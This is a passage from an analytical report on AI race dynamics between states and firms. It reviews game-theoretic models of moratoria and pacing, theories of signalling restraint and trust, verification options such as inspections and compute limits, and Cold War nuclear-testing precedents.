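When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly, restraint is also easier to sustain while AGI still seems some way off. Each round brings some ordinary returns from AI and some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose accelerating alone would gain a country 1 point if AGI arrived in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10%, the ordinary returns from the baseline pace need to be only 0.11 points higher than those from accelerating to cancel the temptation to accelerate. If the chance is 50%, they need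 to be a full point higher.

### A moratorium between two unequal states

In most of these models the players are evenly matched, unlike the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one state a lead and ask when each would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Their "frontrunner" and "laggard" are the leader and follower in this report.

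Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers, in the largest of which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. There are three possible outcomes:

- A safe win is worth 1.
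- A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and does the same job as enmity.
- A catastrophe costs both sides *C*, which can be greater than 1.

Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, a catastrophe can be worse than defeat even when *W* is 1.

If both states choose the same policy, a state that leads by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A small σ means the stronger side nearly always wins, so σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Racing against a state that has paused adds 0.15 to the racing state's lead.

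Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. The paper's conditions then reduce to two. A state answers a pause with a pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1,

and it answers racing with a pause if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)*q* − 1.

The formulas are the same for both states except for the value of *q*. A leader will probably win anyway, so racing adds danger for little gain. A follower has much more to gain from speed because it will probably lose, so it must fear catastrophe more than a leader does before it will pause.

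With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these results for different values of *C*:

| Lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The paper calls these four worlds Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Trust is the stag hunt. In Subversion, which has no counterpart in a game between equals, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the follower uses the pause to try to overtake it.

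A lead therefore raises the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, but lowers the cost at which it becomes the only stable outcome. Level states can agree to pause at a cost of 1.6, but they could still end up racing until the cost reaches 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, a mutual pause isn't stable until the cost reaches 3.6, but above that level it is the only stable outcome and requires no trust. The follower's fear of catastrophe has to rise, so on these numbers, convincing Beijing that superintelligence is dangerous would do more for a moratorium than convincing Washington.

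The thresholds fall if winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. For evenly matched states, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes possible, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers it to about 0.8. The same change lowers the cost above which racing is no longer stable, from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues present σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, one side always wins, so σ measures only uncertainty about which one. Even if both states pause, one still wins and reaches superintelligence safely, so the model's moratorium is closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence with full precautions than to a ban.

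The claim that conditions for a moratorium are improving is weaker than the model. It rests on evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, including open letters, American polls, the 28-country Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the US government adopted its AI Action Plan, and we can learn little from it about how Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

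### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Pacing is a third option besides pausing and racing, and Amodei called for it in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh published a model of pacing later that month in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

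A firm that pauses above the threshold is still running systems that nobody knows how to make safe, so the danger lasts until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A*₁ facing a rival with *A*₂ earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂). Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

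Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firm stands:

- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they stop until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- A follower races until it draws level.
- A leader chooses the best moment to start making way. It may race a little further first, and then it slows or stops until its rival or the threshold catches up.

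The simplest case has a flat hazard, λ, which is the same at any distance above the threshold. Take two tied firms at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and racing 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ), each relative to current profits. Joint pacing is therefore at least as good as joint racing when

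λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If safety advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.15 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that is about a 14% chance of disaster in the first year of racing and 53% within five years.

This comparison assumes that the two firms always move together, but either could still gain by racing while its rival paces. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.2 and the hazard is 0.2, so that both firms would be better off if both paced. If both pace, each firm's profits grow at 0.15 a year. If one races and its rival never reacts, the racing firm's profits grow at α − β*g*, or 0.4, less 0.2 for the hazard. That leaves 0.2, which is still higher than 0.15.

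A firm gains from racing alone against such a rival until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 in the example. The difference between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, the harm that a firm's extra speed does to its rival. A firm deciding alone ignores that harm, which two firms deciding together would count.

Between the cutoffs, a firm keeps pacing because its rival would respond to racing by racing too. If the rival responds immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no lead and only turns joint pacing into joint racing, which is worse for it. Under a grim trigger strategy, which makes this threat explicit, both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever.

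The paper's main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions. Where the hazard isn't flat, it uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and threshold, and not on how the firms got there:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
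| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 0.15 | Racing is stable, and tied firms at the threshold can't pace forever |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.15 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 0.25 | Pacing is stable, but racing in all circumstances isn't |

Racing isn't stable in the last region because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Only a leader gains this way. The hazard depends on the more capable firm, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

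The middle region is a stag hunt played over time. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the safety threshold and slows to the pace of safety while the follower closes the gap. If the rival follows the pacing strategy, both firms then pace indefinitely and the danger never returns. If the rival is committed to racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a leader that expected its rival to race would still race.

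Even firms that follow the pacing strategy don't pace from every starting point. In the flat-hazard example, with a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.4, tied firms above the threshold would stop only if safety could catch up within about seven months. If the wait were longer, they would do better to keep racing, because of the lost growth and continuing danger during the pause. Two firms that both see the advantage of pacing can therefore wait too long to start.

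### Why faster safety research may not end the race

When safety progresses faster, firms that keep to the threshold can move faster, so they give up less by pacing. With a flat hazard, both cutoffs fall towards zero as *g* approaches 1, so even a small hazard is enough to end racing.

The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms, racing firms pull ahead of it only slowly. They would give up less by pacing, but racing is also less dangerous, and neither effect fully outweighs the other. In the paper's example, with *r* = 3, α = 2 and β = 1, racing remains stable at any hazard slope below about 4, however close *g* comes to 1.

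Fudenberg and Koh still find that faster safety progress favours pacing on the whole. They find the same for a higher hazard and, when the hazard rises with distance, for more patient firms. But safety research can't be relied on to end the race by itself. A breakthrough that made AI safer at every level of capability would lower the hazard and so make racing more attractive.

Cooperation between the firms also doesn't guarantee safety. When strategies can depend on past conduct and the hazard is moderate, sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development, each holding back while the other advances, than by pacing. This arrangement may leave everyone else in more danger than pacing would.

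### When progress stays hidden

The threat to race back works only if the rival notices the new capability. AI companies keep models in-house before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profits and risk.

A firm that secretly races during a lag of *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. The rival then races too, but the lead is permanent, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. The firm gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

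Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag, because racing doesn't pay even against a rival that never responds. Between them there is a maximum lag. With the values used above, including a discount rate of 0.4, the paper's formula gives:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | none |
| 0.16 | 5 months |
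| 0.20 | 2.6 years |
| 0.24 | 8.3 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, a few months of secrecy can undo pacing, but joint racing remains stable however long the secrecy lasts.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedding an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, to track that progress, which would shorten the lag without requiring an earlier release. Hidden progress may be more tempting in practice than in the model, where an undeployed system earns nothing and endangers no one. Real companies can use undeployed systems to speed up their research, so a secret lead could grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*, and the hidden system could cause a disaster before the rival knew about it.

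### Identical firms and a shared fear

The two firms in the model have the same top speed, so a follower can never overtake a leader that keeps racing. A follower short of chips might be slower, and the leader would have less to fear from its retaliation. A follower that copied the leader's methods might be faster. Adding more firms would probably make pacing harder too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number, firms race even when AGI is a losing bet for all of them, and a pact between two companies does little to restrain a third.

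The analysis also assumes that the firms agree on the size of the danger. In the example where pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 0.15, they might disagree. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.1, the first wants to pace, but the second would rather both raced. The first can't deter the second by threatening to race, so the less worried firm decides the outcome. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a careful state lowers its standards when its rival worries less about disaster.

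In the model, a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and they give no weight to harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took wider losses into account. This assumption matters a great deal in a fast-growing industry. If joint racing doubled profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and with *g* at 0.5 joint pacing would pay only if racing carried at least a 29% chance of disaster in its first year. The forum post reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, but that is a total risk, not an annual one. Executives who care only about profits might therefore favour racing, but they could favour pacing if they also gave weight to their own lives and everyone else's.

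The model also assumes that the firms' speed doesn't affect the speed of safety research. If researchers need frontier models to learn how to control them, slowing the frontier would also slow the threshold, and pacing would help less. If a slowdown instead freed people and computing power for safety work, pacing would help more. The model omits the direct cost of development, which gives real companies another reason to go slower.

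*Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper from July, relaxes a different assumption, that each firm knows its rival is rational. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the risk of disaster ends when both have stopped. If rational firms can immediately see each other stop, they never race past the point where the danger outweighs the gain from further progress. A permanent stop reassures the rival in a way that an ordinary pause does not, which is probably why racing is harder to escape in the September model.

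Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, in a setting dangerous enough that each rational firm would stop if the other did. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race endlessly. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting faster that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, since each firm may then wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

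In a footnote to each paper, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Part of this extension works well. If a state cares almost entirely about its position relative to its rival, β is nearly as large as α. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is then close to zero, because two states that speed up together gain almost nothing, while the upper cutoff stays at (1 − *g*)α. Concern for relative power would therefore widen the range in which pacing and racing are both stable, whereas for Catalini and colleagues it produces a prisoner's dilemma. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model each side can see the other speed up and respond.

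States may be less able than companies to tell who is ahead or to threaten to race back. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In the model, a company that falls behind loses only some of its profits and can keep racing. A state's rival might gain enough of a lead to disable the state's weapons or AI projects, and the state could then no longer credibly threaten to race back.

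## How a rival interprets restraint

In most of the race models, each competitor knows what the other wants and eventually sees what it does. In a real race, a follower that sees the leader slow down has to guess why. Political scientists have studied such guesses since the Cold War, mostly in relation to armies and missiles.

### Fearful rivals and ambitious ones

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that don't want to attack anyone can still end up in an arms race. The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. AI can also serve both defense and attack. A model that finds holes in American software so that engineers can patch them can also find holes in Chinese software,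 and Beijing can't tell from the model's existence which use its owners intend.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more than anything else. In the stag hunt, this is the fear of ending up with 0. He quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases, in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built, and favoured building. The author never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

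MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two ways of misjudging a rival that Jervis described in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid, and restraint calms it. Pressure frightens it into becoming more aggressive, which the first side takes as proof of hostility and answers with more pressure, so a small quarrel grows into a large one. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious, and restraint encourages it. It takes a concession as a sign of weakness, demands more, and may not believe the other side when it finally stands firm.

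The MIT handout also lists conditions that favour one model or the other. Firmness is safest against a rival that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, because it is more likely to conclude that its threats worked. They are also riskier when they give away something cumulative, which makes it easier for the rival to take more later.

An AI lead is probably cumulative, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Even a follower with modest aims might become more ambitious if a pause let it catch up. But a leader that slows down because it fears an accident isn't giving in to a threat, so the follower has less reason to conclude that threats work. The deterrence model fits a pause better if the follower had demanded it.

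Mistaking a frightened rival for an aggressor can be dangerous, and so can the reverse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, assured the Senate that only a would-be aggressor had cause to fear the NATO treaty, which made any Soviet objection evidence of Soviet guilt. An American official who assumes everyone knows American AI is defensive will likewise interpret Chinese acceleration as evidence of aggressive intent. Robert Jervis also warns that people alert to spirals of mutual fear can mistake an aggressor for a frightened state, as the British did with Hitler.

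### How far a pause should raise trust

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) use the political scientist Andrew Kydd's definition of trustworthiness. A player is trustworthy if it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, as in the stag hunt, and untrustworthy if it would rather race alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The definition concerns only what a player wants, so an honest government that would rather race alone is untrustworthy in this sense.

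Suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is trustworthy, and then sees it pause. Suppose also that trustworthy leaders would pause 60% of the time in these circumstances and untrustworthy ones 20%. Of 100 leaders, 50 are trustworthy, and 30 of those pause. Of the 50 untrustworthy leaders, 10 pause. So 30 of the 40 leaders that pause are trustworthy, and the follower should raise its estimate from 50% to 75%.

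If untrustworthy leaders would pause half the time, 25 of them pause along with the 30 trustworthy ones, so a rival's trust in a leader who pauses rises only to 30/55, or about 55%.

| Trustworthy leaders that pause | Untrustworthy leaders that pause | Trust after a pause | Trust if the leader carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

In the stag hunt, restraint is the better choice when the rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain. If trustworthy leaders keep restraining and untrustworthy ones soon go back to racing, only a sustained pause persuades the follower to slow down.

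Under Bayes' rule, a pause multiplies a follower's odds that the leader is trustworthy by the chance that a trustworthy leader would pause divided by the chance that an untrustworthy one would. This ratio is 3 in the first row and 1.2 in the second. To reach two-thirds trust, or odds of 2 to 1, a follower that starts at even odds needs a ratio of 2, one that starts at one-third trust needs 4, and one that starts at one-tenth needs 18. A pause with a ratio of 3 would raise trust from one-third to only 60%.

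A pause is therefore more persuasive the less likely an untrustworthy leader is to make it, compared with a trustworthy one. A pause that only 6% of trustworthy leaders and 2% of untrustworthy ones would make is as persuasive as the one in the first row.

A follower may trust the leader's intentions and still doubt what it will do, because even a trustworthy leader may start racing again if it doubts the follower. If one in five trustworthy leaders would do so, a follower that is 75% sure the leader is trustworthy can expect only a 60% chance of continued restraint, which is below the threshold. The follower then has to reassure the leader before the leader's own reassurance can work.

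All this assumes that the follower is playing a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice however much the follower trusts the leader. Raising its confidence in the leader's sincerity from 50% to 100% only reduces the advantage of racing from 1.5 points to 1. Even a follower certain that the leader is sincere would treat the pause as a chance to get ahead.

### Believing is not the same as reciprocating

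Two numbers determine how belief affects the response. Keep the payoff for mutual restraint at 4 and the payoff for restraining alone at 0, and vary what a player gets from racing alone and from a race between both:

| Game | Racing alone | Both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | Restrain | Race |
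| Chicken | 5 | −1 | Race | Restrain |
| Harmony | 3 | −1 | Restrain | Restrain |

A follower that believes its rival has paused also pauses in the stag hunt and in Harmony, but exploits the pause by racing in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. A follower that thinks the pause is a sham races in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In Chicken and Harmony it slows down anyway, because it fears the technology more than it fears losing. This can happen only if the follower's own racing adds to the danger. In the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, it adds no danger once the rival is sure to race.

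Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other. Jervis notes that a conflict turns into this game when a complete breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both sides. A reassuring signal backfires in Chicken because, with the payoffs in the table, a follower does better to race once it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to hold back. The pause that raises trust from 50% to 75% leads this follower to race, though it would have led a stag-hunt player to cooperate. A leader in Chicken gains by seeming determined to carry on, and Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation among the usual tactics. Two governments that used such tactics with superintelligence would be taking an enormous risk.

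A follower's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it believes. If the follower speeds up after a pause, the leader may conclude that it needs to offer better proof of its restraint, when the follower was already convinced and saw a chance to get ahead. Better proof helps in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the leader would have to make racing alone less rewarding, for example by staying ready to resume at once. If the follower slows down, it may have done so because results from its own laboratories frightened it. A leader that mistook this for trust might count on cooperation that would end as soon as the follower felt safer.

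### Signals that cost something

An untrustworthy leader will copy any signal that requires a small enough sacrifice. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters or other audiences will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, as a state does when it mobilises troops.

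For a sincere leader, tying hands seems better than sinking costs, because a leader who keeps a promise never incurs the penalty for breaking it but bears sunk costs in full. But Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such penalties work better for threats than for reassurance. Voters who would punish a president for backing down from a threat may not mind if he abandons a promise of restraint to an adversary. In the experiments Yoder cites, breaking an assurance brought a smaller political penalty than abandoning a threat, or none. However, a 2025 survey experiment by Takei found that such penalties can make assurances credible. Still, an American laboratory that ended a pause early to stay ahead of China could probably expect more praise than punishment at home.

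Sunk costs have a different weakness. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their question concerns the use of AI rather than its development, but much of their reasoning also applies to a pause. An aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power has more to gain than a benign one if its rivals don't interfere, so it will accept any sunk cost that a benign state would. Seeing a state accept the cost therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help rivals tell which kind of state it is.

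That argument is strongest when the sacrifice is money. A real pause sacrifices time, which a racer can least spare, so it should hurt an untrustworthy leader more than a trustworthy one. This difference disappears if the untrustworthy leader can secretly keep working.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs come later, whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them by behaving as it said it would. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

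Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They call the idea speculative. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with powerful AI might be able to take them back by force.

Shifts in power make all of these signals less convincing. A rising state has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it will act later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with American-led institutions. A China with hostile plans would have done the same to avoid containment while its economy grew. In an AI race both sides can look like the rising power, the follower because it is catching up and the leader because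 it may be close to superintelligence. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A government that is sincere when it announces a pause can later lose an election, or lose its scruples once it has a chance at dominance.

### Reassurance in small steps

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) offers a more hopeful theory, in which trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This should often be true, because restraint exposes both kinds to exploitation, but untrustworthy players also give up what they would gain by exploiting the rival.

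Kydd's model has two rounds, a trial with stakes of α and a main round with stakes of 1. In the main round, Yoder and Haynes give a trustworthy player 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for racing alone, and an untrustworthy player 1 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone. Either type gets 0 if both players race and −1 if it restrains alone. Payoffs in the trial are these amounts multiplied by α.

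Let *t* be each player's initial trust, and suppose that each treats restraint in the trial as proof of trustworthiness. A trustworthy player that restrains in the trial expects *t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α over the two rounds. If it races instead, it expects *t*α from the trial and nothing afterwards, because it has made itself look untrustworthy. When trust is below one half, restraint is better if

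α < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

An untrustworthy player that races in the trial expects 2*t*α. If it pretends, it expects *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α, which includes the prize for exploiting a trusting partner in the main round. It prefers to race, and so reveals itself, if

α > 2*t*.

The trial round separates trustworthy rivals from the rest only if its stakes fall within a certain range. If each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, the stakes must be between 0.67 and 2 times those of the main round. At 20%, the range is 0.40 to 0.67, and at 10% it is 0.20 to 0.25. Kydd is right that suitable stakes always exist, but when rivals deeply distrust each other, the range is so narrow that two governments would be lucky to find it.

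Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money in 18 sessions. Restraint in the trial was better evidence of good intentions when more was at stake. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who restrained at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But trustworthy players were less willing to risk restraint when the stakes were high, so mutual restraint in the main round was most common when the trial's stakes were moderate, as Kydd predicted.

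But people cooperated much less than the theory implies. When initial trust was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players ended up in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. These were students playing for about a dollar a round, with no secrets and no doubt about what the other had just done. Governments have more experience and more at stake, but their situation is also far more confusing.

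The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of gradual reassurance in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to respond in kind. Others can check each step, and no step leaves the first side unable to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but only as much as it must, and remains ready to resume conciliatory steps. For AI, the steps might range from a month's delay in one release to a verified halt in the largest training runs.

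Osgood's method requires patience, since the first side keeps going for a while even if the rival doesn't respond. Small steps limit the loss if the rival cheats, and Jervis recommends breaking up large transactions for the same reason. But together they build less trust than they would if each were independent evidence. Four independent steps, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 5, enough to lift a trust of one in three above the threshold. A leader that has decided to deceive, however, will take every step that requires little sacrifice, so the follower learns little from the fourth that it didn't learn from the first. At some point the leader has to do something that a deceiver would find painful.

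### Why an AI power might slow down

Trustworthiness is only part of what a follower wants to know, because a leader may slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with its rival. At least five explanations fit the same announcement:

| Explanation | Observations that would support it |
|---|---|
| Real fear of the technology | The leader moves chips and staff to safety work, describes the danger in detail and says in advance what result would end the pause |
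| Technical trouble | Training runs fail or start again, new models disappoint, and speed returns once engineers fix the fault |
| Shortage of compute | Data centres open late, the company rations its products, and the slowdown ends when chips arrive |
| An attempt to freeze the ranking | The leader proposes limits that preserve its advantage and rejects any that would let the follower draw level |
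| Hidden progress | Electricity use and chip purchases stay high, inspectors can't enter some sites, and the next release is too good for the time supposedly lost |

These explanations account for the difference between the two pauses in the Bayesian example. When chips are short or a training run has failed, many untrustworthy leaders would slow down too, so the chance that such a leader pauses rises from 20% towards 50%. A pause is most informative when the leader has plenty of chips and a new model that works well, because the main possibilities left are fear, freezing and concealment.

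A leader's real fear of superintelligence is hard to distinguish from an attempt to lock in its lead, partly because a government may both fear the technology and think the world is safer if it stays ahead. The terms it will accept are the best guide to its motives. Yoder argues that an arms agreement signals good intentions only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 25. A freeze preserves the four-to-one ratio, while a common ceiling of 50 halves the leader's compute and lets the follower double its own. A leader that offers the ceiling probably isn't trying to lock in its lead, though one that refuses may still fear superintelligence.

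Hidden progress is the hardest to rule out, because the follower needs evidence that something doesn't exist. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Some of the signs in the table are also ambiguous. High electricity use might come from serving customers or from safety research, and a company that stops publishing might be hiding a breakthrough or trying to keep a dangerous method from spreading.

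Both sides also have reasons to obscure why they act as they do. Yoder notes that states trying to reassure others blame their unfriendly acts on causes the others care little about. A leader that continued some training could call it defensive or medical work, and a leader stopped by a shortage could claim it had stopped on principle. Even without deception, a foreign ministry can mistake a business decision for a political signal, because commercial developers may weigh trade-offs differently from governments.

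In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do or intend, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. A secretive slowdown could prolong that period, but her argument depends largely on transparency, and a slowdown can be transparent too. In the same collection, Miles Brundage says that speed itself makes countries and companies cut corners, which is closer to what the race models predict.

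### Inspectors, compute limits and unreleased models

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, sorts AI policies by the four kinds of cost. It classes public promises to test models as tying hands, testing facilities and licensing rules as sunk costs, systems for tracking chips in data centres as installment costs, and more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Most of these would be weak evidence of restraint now, because a developer can build a testing centre, or study how its models work, while racing as fast as it can. The paper is about showing good intentions in AI generally, and a follower that wants to know whether the leader has slowed down needs more specific evidence.

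When the leader in an AI race decides not to release a model, that is decent evidence that it is cautious about deployment but poor evidence that the race has slowed, because the leader can keep using the model itself. An untrustworthy leader may even prefer to keep its best model from competitors.

A published compute limit is a more credible sign of restraint if it is below what the leader planned to use. Such a limit holds back a leader that wants to race more than one that wanted to slow down anyway, so it helps a rival distinguish between them. Large data centres and their power supplies are also hard to hide, which makes a breach easier to detect. But better algorithms let a developer make progress with the same number of chips, so a limit that constrains the developer in January may no longer do so by December.

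Outside inspections give the follower the best evidence that the leader has really slowed down, because a leader that is racing in secret would risk exposure by allowing them and one that has slowed down would not. But the follower has to trust the inspectors, and Beijing may not trust an American nonprofit that satisfies Washington. The follower might want to help choose the inspectors or have its own people among them.

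Inspection creates a different risk for honest leaders, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a laboratory is hiding nothing will also see methods worth stealing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is unusually difficult to monitor because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that checking one exposes secrets about the other. CSET had noted the same conflict between transparency and security in 2023.

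Yoder and Haynes report that sceptics of reassurance describe a "Goldilocks problem", in which a signal that is safe to send is easy to fake, and one that is too hard to fake is too dangerous to send. For a leader that is six months ahead, a six-month halt would be very persuasive but could use up the whole lead. A two-week halt would be safe, but an untrustworthy leader could make it just as easily. A pause meant to reassure one competitor also gives all the others a chance to catch up.

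The follower can make deception less attractive by limiting how much it rewards a pause. Yoder suggests a limited form of hedging, in which a state keeps up some opposition whatever the other side does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. In an AI race, the follower might continue at a moderate pace during the leader's pause and slow further only as it sees more evidence that the pause is sincere. A trustworthy leader would have to tolerate this for a while without treating it as betrayal.

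The leader can protect itself by keeping the ability to restart quickly, but this weakens the signal. In the July model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms reassure each other by stopping for good, and a pause that leaves the leader ready to restart can't offer the same reassurance. Inspection helps somewhat. Jervis observes that it can't guarantee a rival's future intentions but does give warning of danger, so the leader could keep its data centres ready and the follower would still have time to react if they started up again. This arrangement would reduce the leader's risk of being overtaken but make its methods easier to copy.

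## What earlier cases of military restraint show

Rivals had to interpret each other's restraint long before AI, and some left records of what they believed. In 1963 and 1991, one superpower showed restraint and the other responded in kind within days. When the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The naval limits of the 1920s held for battleships, but countries competed in other kinds of ship instead.

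### Nuclear testing

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick and went ahead with the American tests. In August, with most of them done, he offered to stop if treaty talks began. The Soviet Union held another round of tests that autumn, and by early November all three nuclear powers had stopped.

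The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, an American ally that had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis of August 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb within two days. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, at roughly 50 megatons.

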